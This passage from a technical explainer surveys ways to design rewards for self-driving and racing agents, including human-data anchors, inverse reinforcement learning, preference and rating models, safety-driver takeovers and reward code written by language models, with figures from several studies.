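With 30 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds. But road departures more than doubled, so the share of clean arrivals hardly changed. The differences in at-fault collisions between 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours are within the margin of error.

Ten minutes of data made the policy worse overall. At-fault collisions fell, but not-at-fault collisions rose from 0.6 to 2.5 percent, perhaps because the car drove so slowly or hesitantly that replayed cars ran into it.

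SMART trained on the same 30 minutes of Waymo recordings had at-fault collisions in 12.5 percent of scenes. Similarity among the recordings therefore can't alone explain the result, even if 30 minutes covers most of what they contain. SMART's low share of clean arrivals is weaker evidence, since the self-play policies are given their destination and a motion predictor like SMART normally has to predict where the car is going.

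The remaining at-fault collisions were also milder. The researchers estimated how much each impact would change the car's velocity, a common proxy for the risk of injury. The average change fell from 2.10 to 1.78 m/s, and the largest from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s. The share above 15 mph (6.7 m/s) fell from 23.3 to 2.0 percent. The researchers count 213 and 62 at-fault collisions, but those percentages match 20 out of 86 and 1 out of 51, so the severity figures may cover only some of the collisions.

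The WOSAC score, which measures similarity to human driving, rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of human data and didn't improve with more. The policy's average distance from the recorded human's position fell by more than half along the road, to 5.6 m, and by nearly half sideways, to 1.3 m. In the videos, the anchored policy kept longer gaps, avoided cutting in and gave way at intersections. The Tartu researchers couldn't find a general reward term for giving way.

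The anchor that produced these changes drove poorly on its own. Fitted to 30 minutes of data, it predicted the human's exact action 36 percent of the time and reached its destination cleanly in only 37 percent of scenes. The policy learned to drive mostly from self-play and used the anchor to choose among ways of driving.

### The number of maps

The 30-minute figure covers only the recordings whose actions the anchor copies. The self-play scenes also take their road layouts, starting positions and destinations from recorded traffic, and 50,000 scenes of nine seconds each come to 125 hours. The policy never sees how people drove in those scenes, but it learns from where they started and ended up.

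Cornelisse and colleagues varied the number of these scenes, or maps, separately from the human driving data. The table shows at-fault collisions among replayed drivers in the 200 most interactive test scenes.

| Training maps | No human driving data | Anchor from 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

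Increasing the number of maps from 10 to 10,000 cut the collision rate by more than 90 percent, with or without an anchor. Adding the anchor cut it by a fifth to a half. Using more than 10,000 maps didn't help on these hard scenes. Human driving data can't make up for a lack of varied scenes, so an engineer with only a few hundred maps should probably collect more before refining the anchor.

### The small-scale predecessor

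Cornelisse and Vinitsky introduced the method to driving in 2024 as Human-Regularized PPO (HR-PPO). It also used 30 minutes of human data, but its simulator ran at only about 2,000 steps a second, which limited training to 200 scenes and 140 million steps over five days. The only reward was +1 for reaching the destination. A car that crashed disappeared from the scene and could no longer earn the +1.

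On 10,000 unseen scenes, the policy without an anchor collided in 8.9 percent of cases among copies of itself and 27.3 percent among replayed humans. With the anchor, the figures were 6.4 and 14.7 percent. The difference was largest where drivers had to coordinate. In training scenes where a car's path crossed at least one other car's, the policy without an anchor hit something 40 to 65 percent of the time among replayed humans. The anchored policy's collision rate among replayed humans stayed within about 8 percentage points of its rate among copies of itself.

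Cornelisse and Vinitsky also repeated the training ten times on a smaller set of 50 scenes. When driving among copies of themselves, the anchored policies collided in 5.0 percent of cases on average, against 3.3 percent for the others. This fits the argument about conventions, since an anchor helps by moving the policy towards habits that humans share, and among copies any consistent habit works.

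Policies in the 2026 study had far fewer collisions, but they also trained for about 140 times as many steps and on up to 250 times as many scenes. The anchoring method had hardly changed, so most of the improvement probably came from scale.

### A larger reference model

If a poor anchor helps this much, a good one might help more. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced the small anchor with CAT-K, a version of SMART that had also trained in simulation. This reference model had learned from Waymo's full training set and sees the whole scene, whereas the policy sees only what is within 50 m of its car. The policy needs the reference model only during training, and the finished policy network is about a fiftieth of the reference model's size.

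At every step, the SPACeR method adds a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives to the policy's action. It also penalises the KL divergence, but with the policy and the reference model swapped, using D(π ‖ τ) instead of D(τ ‖ π).

Swapping τ and π changes which mistakes are penalized most. Suppose the reference model again waits 80 percent of the time, and the policy always pulls out. D(τ ‖ π) is then infinite, because the policy never waits and humans often do. D(π ‖ τ) is only ln(1 / 0.2) = 1.61, so the policy can commit to one of several human choices without an infinite penalty.

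Now suppose the policy drives along the pavement 10 percent of the time and otherwise copies the reference model, which never does so. D(π ‖ τ) is infinite, but D(τ ‖ π) is only ln(1 / 0.9) = 0.11. With the weight of 0.075 from the 2026 study, the penalty would be less than 0.01. (Real networks give every action at least a tiny probability, so neither divergence is ever quite infinite.)

One flaw in the extra reward for probable actions is that a policy can earn more by never passing the truck than by imitating the reference model perfectly. Waiting earns ln 0.8 = −0.22 and pulling out earns ln 0.2 = −1.61. A policy that always waits therefore averages −0.22, while a perfect imitator averages −0.50.

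Tests on WOSAC support this. A policy trained only on task rewards scored 0.70. Adding the reward for probable actions gave 0.69, while adding the divergence penalty instead gave 0.73. When Chang and colleagues then removed the reward for arriving and kept only the divergence penalty and the penalties for collisions and road departures, the score rose to 0.74. The divergence penalty kept the cars moving even without a reward for arriving. That is enough for background traffic, which SPACeR is designed for, but a taxi must also reach its passenger's destination.

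The main comparison gives realism and the distance from the human's path in the closest of each model's simulated runs:

| Method | Realism | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play without an anchor | 0.710 | 12.7 m |
| HR-PPO | 0.716 | 12.3 m |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 m |
| SMART | 0.720 | 1.8 m |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 1.5 m |

(The set-ups differ from those of the 2026 study, so the scores aren't comparable between the two.)

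SPACeR was much closer to human driving than HR-PPO here, but the quality of the reference model mattered less than one might expect. The SPACeR policy still scored 0.73 with a reference model a tenth of the size, which scored only 0.64. SPACeR's advantage may come more from the form of the penalty or the wider view of the scene than from the size of the reference model.

Cornelisse and colleagues also point out that pedestrians and cyclists in SPACeR's main experiments replayed their recorded paths during training, so the policy learned from real human movement as well as from the reference model. In their own self-play, the policy controlled every road user. A large reference model also takes a lot of compute to run, which limited SPACeR's training to a billion steps.

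### How much reward engineering remains

Cornelisse and colleagues' method leaves the engineer much less to adjust than Gigaflow's nine tuned terms. They describe it as free of reward engineering, but someone still has to choose λ, the weight that trades human-likeness against the outcome. Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried nine values between 0.001 and 0.2 before settling on 0.06. SPACeR has a weight for the divergence, another for the likelihood reward, and penalties of 0.75 for collisions and road departures.

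An anchor also reproduces the errors in its data. In the 2024 study, replaying the recorded drivers' reconstructed actions in the simulator took the car off the road in more than 12 percent of cases. Reinforcement learning corrected most of these errors, but the car still left the road more often as the weight on the anchor increased. The 2026 study used cleaner data, but even there the human's own path crossed a road edge in 0.8 percent of scenes, which could explain part of the increase in road departures from 0.6 to 1.4 percent.

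The data also come from the expert drivers of Waymo's cars, and passengers might prefer a different style. Engineers can read and dispute a preference written into a reward, but to change the preferences in an anchor, they have to find different drivers.

The divergence measures how unusual an action is, not how much harm it does. An emergency stop is rare in ordinary driving, and so is swerving at a cyclist. The reward can distinguish the two if the car hits the cyclist, but not if it only frightens them. Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that it is unclear whether a KL penalty can make up for missing reward terms.

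An anchor also can't teach the policy a rule about something missing from its observations. In the 2026 study, the policy observes its own state, nearby road users, and the lanes, lines and edges of the road, but no traffic lights. On the 1 km drive, it could learn to stop at the red light only from indirect signs, such as other cars stopping. An engineer who adds traffic lights to the observations still has to check that the anchor's data contain enough red lights for the policy to learn from.

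In the main results, the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the tested car. Cornelisse and colleagues also ran their 200 most interactive scenes with IDM cars, which brake for a car ahead. With 50,000 maps, the at-fault collision rate was 3.8 percent without human data, 2.8 percent with 30 minutes, 3.6 percent with 3 hours and 2.2 percent with 30 hours. Each figure has a standard error of 0.3 or 0.4 points, so only 30 hours of human data gave a clear improvement.

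IDM cars aren't human either, so a policy with human habits may have no special advantage among them. Neither test can show how the policy would interact with a human driver who sees the car edging out from behind the truck and decides whether to yield.

An at-fault collision rate of 0.7 percent of scenes is higher than it sounds because each scene lasts at most nine seconds. This works out to an average of at least one at-fault collision per 21 minutes of driving. If the rate stayed the same on longer drives, about one in 13 of the 100-second example drives would include an at-fault collision.

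A longer drive also changes the balance between reward and anchor. At the start of the 1 km drive, discounting with γ = 0.99 shrinks the +1 for arriving to almost nothing. Until the car gets close to its destination, the anchor and the crash penalty would determine nearly everything it does. This might work well, since human drivers keep moving and eventually pass parked trucks. But a weight tuned on drives of 90 decisions may not suit one of 1,000, and the experiments don't cover drives that long.

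Some researchers reject anchors altogether. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that HR-PPO ties the policy to the recorded driving and keeps self-play from exploring beyond it. This restriction is a real drawback for a car meant to handle emergencies better than people do, but it is the reason to use an anchor when the aim is a car that people can predict.

*SHRED* (2026) generates its starting positions with a program and uses neither an anchor nor recorded paths. It trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, so the policies encounter more varied behaviour than copies of a single driver would provide. However, the researchers have to write a separate reward for each type of road user.

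## Rewards learned from people or written by language models

An anchor policy passes on human habits, but the engineer still writes the reward. Other methods derive the reward from people's driving, judgements or takeovers, or have a language model write it. The engineer no longer has to specify every term, but someone still has to check whether the resulting reward is good.

### Demonstrations

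*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from recorded human drives and looks for a reward under which those drives score better than the alternatives. In the simplest version, the engineer chooses measurable features, such as delay and clearance, and the algorithm finds a weight for each.

Suppose a driver behind the parked truck waits 6 seconds for a gap and then passes with 1.2 m of clearance. The features are delay in seconds and clearance in metres, and the reward is w × clearance − delay, where w is the unknown weight.

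| Way of passing | Delay | Clearance | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human driver | 6 s | 1.2 m | 1.2w − 6 |
| Squeezing through an earlier gap | 2 s | 0.5 m | 0.5w − 2 |
| Waiting for an empty road and swinging wide | 20 s | 1.6 m | 1.6w − 20 |

The human's choice is the best of the three for any w between 5.7 and 35, but values within that range can lead to different decisions. For example, when waiting 5 more seconds would give the car another 0.3 m of clearance, it should go now if w is 10 and wait if w is 30.

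More demonstrations narrow the range of rewards that fit them, but never to just one. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes all drives equally good, including the human's. Adding potential-based shaping to any reward leaves the best policies unchanged, so demonstrations can't show whether it was added, however many there are. The usual way to choose one reward is to assume that people pick better drives more often, though not always, and to find the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

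The answer also depends on the features. If the driver waited because a cyclist was coming up from behind, and no feature covers cyclists, the algorithm will attribute the wait to a strong preference for clearance. A neural network can replace the list of features, but then the engineer has no feature weights to read. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models*, object that the method needs expensive expert data and produces rewards that are hard to interpret. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds that the learned rewards often generalise poorly.

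Researchers still use inverse reinforcement learning to learn rewards. For example, *IRL-VLA* (2025) trains a driving policy by imitation, learns a reward network with this method, and then fine-tunes the policy on the network's rewards.

A more direct method rewards the policy for staying close to selected human drives, without searching for weights. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this with TrajHF in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They wanted a planner that drives more assertively than the average of its training data, so they collected about 3,800 training clips in which people had driven that way. For each scene, the planner generates eight four-second paths. The reward for each path is the negative of its distance from the human's path, with the average distance and the final distance weighted equally. Training then raises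 the probability of paths whose rewards are above the average of the eight. A small imitation term keeps the planner from losing its earlier driving behavior.

In one test scene, people and a parked vehicle were in the lane ahead, and a car was in the oncoming lane. The original planner followed behind the people, while the fine-tuned one planned to go around them through the oncoming lane.

Five professional annotators compared the planners on 199 clips without knowing which planner produced each path. They rated TrajHF's path at least as good as the original planner's in 75 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent for a planner trained by ordinary imitation of the same assertive clips. On normal driving, TrajHF reduced the average distance from the human's path by 13 percent, while the imitation planner increased it by 18 percent.

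The annotators judged whether the paths were assertive enough, not whether they were safe. The researchers also picked clips where the original planner clearly missed the desired style, so the comparison favours both fine-tuned versions.

Li, Ren and colleagues trained the planner with a reward based on distance from a human's path. This kind of distance is a poor measure of whether the car overtakes, because a path that overtakes a little more slowly than the human did can be far from the recording. They describe this problem only when discussing evaluation, and it is why they asked people to judge the results.

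### Comparisons

People who can't write down a reward, or drive the way they would like to be driven, can often say which of two drives they prefer. The standard way to turn such choices into a reward is the *Bradley-Terry model*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

R is the reward for a whole drive, usually computed by a neural network trained to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. If two drives have equal rewards, the model predicts that people will split evenly between them. If drive A's reward is 1 higher than the other's, it predicts that 73 percent of people will choose A.

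Suppose 80 percent of people prefer a patient pass around the truck to a tight one, and 70 percent prefer the tight pass to staying behind the truck. The first result implies a reward difference of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, and the second a difference of 0.85. The model then predicts that 90 percent will prefer the patient pass to staying behind the truck, although nobody has compared those two.

The model estimates how much better one drive is than another from how consistently people choose it, so it can understate how bad a crash is. Suppose 99 percent of people prefer arriving to staying parked, and 99 percent prefer staying parked to crashing. Both differences in reward are then 4.6, so crashing is as far below staying parked as arriving is above it. A policy trained on this reward would set off whenever it had more than an even chance of arriving, as it would with the reward of +1 and −1.

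Asking more people doesn't help much. With a reward difference of 10, only one answer in 22,000 would favour the crash, so hardly any survey could be used to distinguish a difference of 10 from one of 10,000. The engineer would have to set the crash penalty separately or ask about risks directly, for example whether people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of a crash to save a minute.

### Ratings

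In Waymo's dataset *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), people score possible paths for the car instead of comparing them. The dataset contains 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as roadworks or an animal on the road. For one moment in a recording, trained raters choose three possible five-second paths, including at least one that should be good, and score each from 0 to 10.

Raters start each path at 10 points and deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more if a path has several faults. The ratings therefore come from a hand-written weighted sum. Under the basic rules, a path with a near miss scores 8, the same as one that brakes needlessly and hesitates.

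A new path gets its score from the rated ones, using a formula called the *Rater Feedback Score* (RFS):

score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here, d is the distance from the rated path divided by a tolerance. It is calculated separately for the forward and sideways directions, and the larger value is used. The formula compares positions after 3 and 5 seconds, uses the rated path that gives the highest score, and averages the scores for the two times, with a minimum score of 4.

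For a rated path that starts at 10 m/s, the sideways tolerance after 3 seconds is 0.95 m. Suppose a path rated 10 passes the truck with 0.9 m to spare. A path 0.9 m closer would scrape the truck but still get a 10, because it is within the tolerance. The formula also ignores everything between the two check times. These flaws might not matter much in a metric, but training on the score rewards a policy for exploiting them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that policies trained this way may overfit to such thresholds, and that preference labels depend on what the raters were told.

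In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) used the score as a reward. They first trained a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, on about 94 hours of recorded driving to predict paths. They then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning on 479 rated moments. As in TrajHF, the model proposed eight paths for each moment, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. This took 12 hours on four GPUs.

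The fine-tuning raised the test score from 7.91 to 7.99, a score that won Waymo's 2025 challenge. The gain is small on a scale from 4 to 10, but there may have been little room for improvement. On the validation set, the model already scored 8.12 before reinforcement learning, and the recorded drives scored 8.13. *DriveMA* (May 2026) reported a test score of 8.08.

Xu, Lin and colleagues compare Poutine with AutoVLA, a similar system rewarded for closeness to the recorded path. AutoVLA gained less from reinforcement learning and scored 7.56. They conclude that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the metric. The two systems also differ in their training data and prompts, so the reward may explain only part of the gap. Among 19 entries to the challenge, closeness to the recorded path was only loosely related to the raters' score.

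Giving a five-second path a single score avoids most of the credit assignment problem, since the model makes one choice and is scored on it immediately. But the car never actually drives the path, so other road users don't react to it, and the car never has to deal with the situation it would be in five seconds later. On the 1 km drive, the policy would have to choose at least 20 such paths in a row.

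### Takeovers

A safety driver who takes over from the car also gives feedback. Each takeover shows two actions in the same situation, the one the car was about to take and the one the person preferred.

HAIM-DRL (2024), where HAIM stands for "human as AI mentor", learns from a person's takeovers without any reward function. It assigns a high value to the person's action and a low value to the car's, then passes these values back to earlier decisions, much as PPO's critic learns to predict later rewards. The person doesn't have to quantify anything and can stop the car before it crashes.

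A takeover is hard to interpret. If the person brakes as the car pulls out around the truck, they may object to the gap, the speed or the clearance, or to pulling out at all. Unless they then drive past the truck, the car learns only to stay behind it. The mistake may also have happened several seconds before the person reacted. When nobody takes over, the driving may have been good, or the person may have been patient or distracted. Takeovers also become rarer as the policy improves, which Kendall and colleagues expected to happen with their own car.

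TrajHF uses takeovers more cautiously, to find relevant scenes rather than to judge individual actions. Most driving reveals little about style, and Li, Ren and colleagues found it inefficient to search by hand for scenes that do. They therefore sorted takeovers into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used the sorted takeovers to write rules or train models that find similar scenes in a large collection of human driving. People then checked a random sample of the results. The planner practises on the situations found this way, and its reward is based on how humans drove in them.

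### Reward code written by a language model

A language model can also write the reward as a short program. A person describes the desired driving in words, the model writes the code, and an algorithm trains a policy on that reward. The language model then receives the results and revises its code.

In an early test on a simple highway simulator, Han and colleagues gave the model the simulator's code and had it revise its reward over five rounds. Its first rewards did worse than the one supplied with the simulator, but training with the final reward led to a 22 percent higher success rate, where success meant making 40 decisions without a collision. The model received results such as the collision rate after each round, so it could revise its reward to improve the success rate, while the simulator's reward was fixed.

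One of its revisions introduced a fault that a test counting only collisions can't detect. The old code scored collisions, speed and lane choice separately and used the lowest score as the reward. The new code used a weighted sum, with 0.6 for avoiding collisions and 0.2 each for speed and lane choice. A car standing still in the right-hand lane would get almost nothing under the old code but 0.8 out of 1 under the new code. The same fault made policies trained on Roach's reward stand still.

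Peng and colleagues ran a broader comparison in CARLA, where a car had to overtake on a multi-lane road. The table gives each method's success rate in dense traffic over 100 trials.

| Reward | Training scenarios | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert's | Target task only | 62% |
| Language model's first attempt | Target task only | 48% |
| Language model's, after five revisions | Target task only | 70% |
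| Expert's | Expert's curriculum | 77% |
| Models' (OGR) | Models' curriculum | 93% |

After five revisions, the language model's reward outperformed the expert's, but the expert did even better by adding a curriculum to the original reward. OGR, the researchers' own system, uses several copies of a vision-language model to design the reward and curriculum together in five stages. At each stage, it tries several versions in parallel and continues with the policy that performs best in testing. Some of OGR's lead may therefore come from having more attempts to choose from.

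### Rewards for a racing game

These experiments used a known measure of success to guide the revisions. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tried to do without one. Gran Turismo 7 is a realistic racing game, and GT Sophy is an agent from Sony AI that outraces top human players. GT Sophy's reward, which experts refined over a long time, has eight terms for things like progress, passing, collisions and jerky steering.

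The researchers gave their system one instruction: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". It then went through four rounds of the following steps:

1. A language model writes ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of several terms. It knows which quantities it can use but doesn't receive the game's code.
2. A filter keeps the five rewards that agree best with the preferences collected in earlier rounds.
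3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains one agent on each of the five.
4. A vision-language model compares every pair of agents, using video and driving data from up to three minutes of racing. A Bradley-Terry model turns the ten comparisons into a ranking.
5. A person watches the best agent and describes in words what is wrong with it. The language model receives this description, along with the agent's reward code and training record, and starts the next round.

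The researchers then used the last reward to train a final agent for five times as long. They tested it by starting it in last place against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. An agent broke the limits if it spent more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They repeated the whole process ten times for each version of the system.

| Version | Runs within the limits | Runs that beat GT Sophy |
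| --- | --- | --- |
| Five rewards per round, feedback from a person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, feedback from a person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five rewards per round, feedback from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The full system matched the results of years of expert work in some runs, but not reliably. The test slightly favoured GT Sophy because the limits were based on GT Sophy's own driving, so it couldn't break them.

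Human feedback made the largest difference. Without it, seven of the ten runs broke the limits, and the rewards tended to get worse from round to round. The person giving feedback only had to comment on one agent per round, but was one of the researchers and knew both the game and reinforcement learning. Someone who can only say that the driving feels wrong might help less.

The vision-language model was a reasonable judge. Ten people who knew the game compared some of the same agents and agreed with one another 79 percent of the time. The model's choices matched theirs 74 percent of the time, but only 63 percent with video alone, when chance would give 50 percent. The model relied mostly on the numerical driving data, which the people didn't need.

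The filter in step 2 probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 comparisons to predict which rewards would produce better agents, and no run collected more than 40. The advantage of writing many rewards per round therefore came mainly from training five agents and keeping the best.

This is automated trial and error. Each run trained 20 agents before the final one. At the speed of GT Sophy's training, which takes about ten days on one GPU and a dozen PlayStation consoles, those 20 agents would need about 40 days. The method keeps the design process that Booth and colleagues warned about, along with the risk of fitting the reward to one algorithm and its settings. Ma and colleagues used one car on one track, so they couldn't check whether the rewards work with other cars or tracks.

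The language model was better at choosing a reward's terms than at setting their weights. All 200 rewards it wrote for training had terms for progress, collisions and staying on the track, and 91 percent had one for smooth driving. By adjusting only the weights, the researchers could make almost all the rewards agree nearly perfectly with the best one. Choosing terms is the easier part of designing a reward, and Ma and colleagues list weight tuning as an open problem.

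### Models that judge the driving directly

A vision-language model can also score the driving directly, without writing any code. At every step, LORD (2024) penalises scenes that resemble a one-sentence description of a collision. The engineer gives the model only that sentence, but has no formula to inspect when the car drives badly. LORD also needed a hand-written bonus for speed before the car would drive in CARLA.

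Scoring every step is also slow and expensive, as Peng and colleagues point out. If one call to the model takes 50 milliseconds and the calls run one after another, scoring 10 million decisions takes almost six days. At the same rate, scoring the 20 billion steps that Cornelisse and colleagues used would take about 32 years. A reward written as code needs the language model only between training runs.

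*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of judgements to one per scene. A planner proposes 12 paths, and a vision-language model receives camera images, an overhead drawing of each path, the car's speed and its route instruction. The model describes the scene, lists the risks and picks the best path. Pairing that path with each of the others gives 11 pairs.

The pairs train the planner directly, without a separate reward network. The method, *Direct Preference Optimization*, uses the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the reward of a path with

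β × ln(new probability of the path ÷ original probability)

where β controls how far the planner may move from its original behaviour. Suppose β is 1, and training doubles the probability of the chosen path and halves that of another. The difference in reward is then ln 2 − ln 0.5 = 1.39, which corresponds to an 80 percent preference for the chosen path. The original planner acts much like an anchor policy here.

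Fine-tuning on Waymo's rare situations raised the Rater Feedback Score by 12 percent over the original planner and reduced the distance from the recorded path by 10 percent. The vision-language model isn't needed in the car, so its slowness doesn't affect driving. One weakness is that choosing a single path doesn't rank the other 11, so a path almost as good as the chosen one is treated the same as one that runs into the truck.

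### Checking a reward when the true one is unknown

If an engineer has a reliable measure of success, as in the highway and overtaking experiments, they can test a learned or generated reward by training a policy on it and measuring the result. But that measure could itself serve as the outcome reward, so the new reward is needed only to make learning easier. The methods above could be more useful when nobody can write such a measure, but then the engineer has nothing to compare the new reward with.

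The obvious substitute is to hold back some of the human judgements and check whether the reward predicts them. But people disagreed about a fifth of the time in the racing experiment, so even a perfect reward would appear to make mistakes. The recorded drives also can't cover everything a policy will do once it starts to maximise the reward.

A test by Ma and colleagues shows how much the second limit can matter. They adjusted the weights of two poor rewards until both agreed almost perfectly with a good reward on a varied set of recorded races, then trained a new agent with each. One agent improved. The other finished in better positions but collided more, and did not match the agent trained with the good reward. Despite this agreement and knowing which reward they were aiming for, the researchers still had to train an agent to discover the difference.

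The eight checks still apply to a reward that nobody wrote by hand, including the comparison between a crash and a parked car. If the reward is a neural network, its training data may not include any crashes, so the engineer should test it on many different crashes before trusting the result of that comparison.
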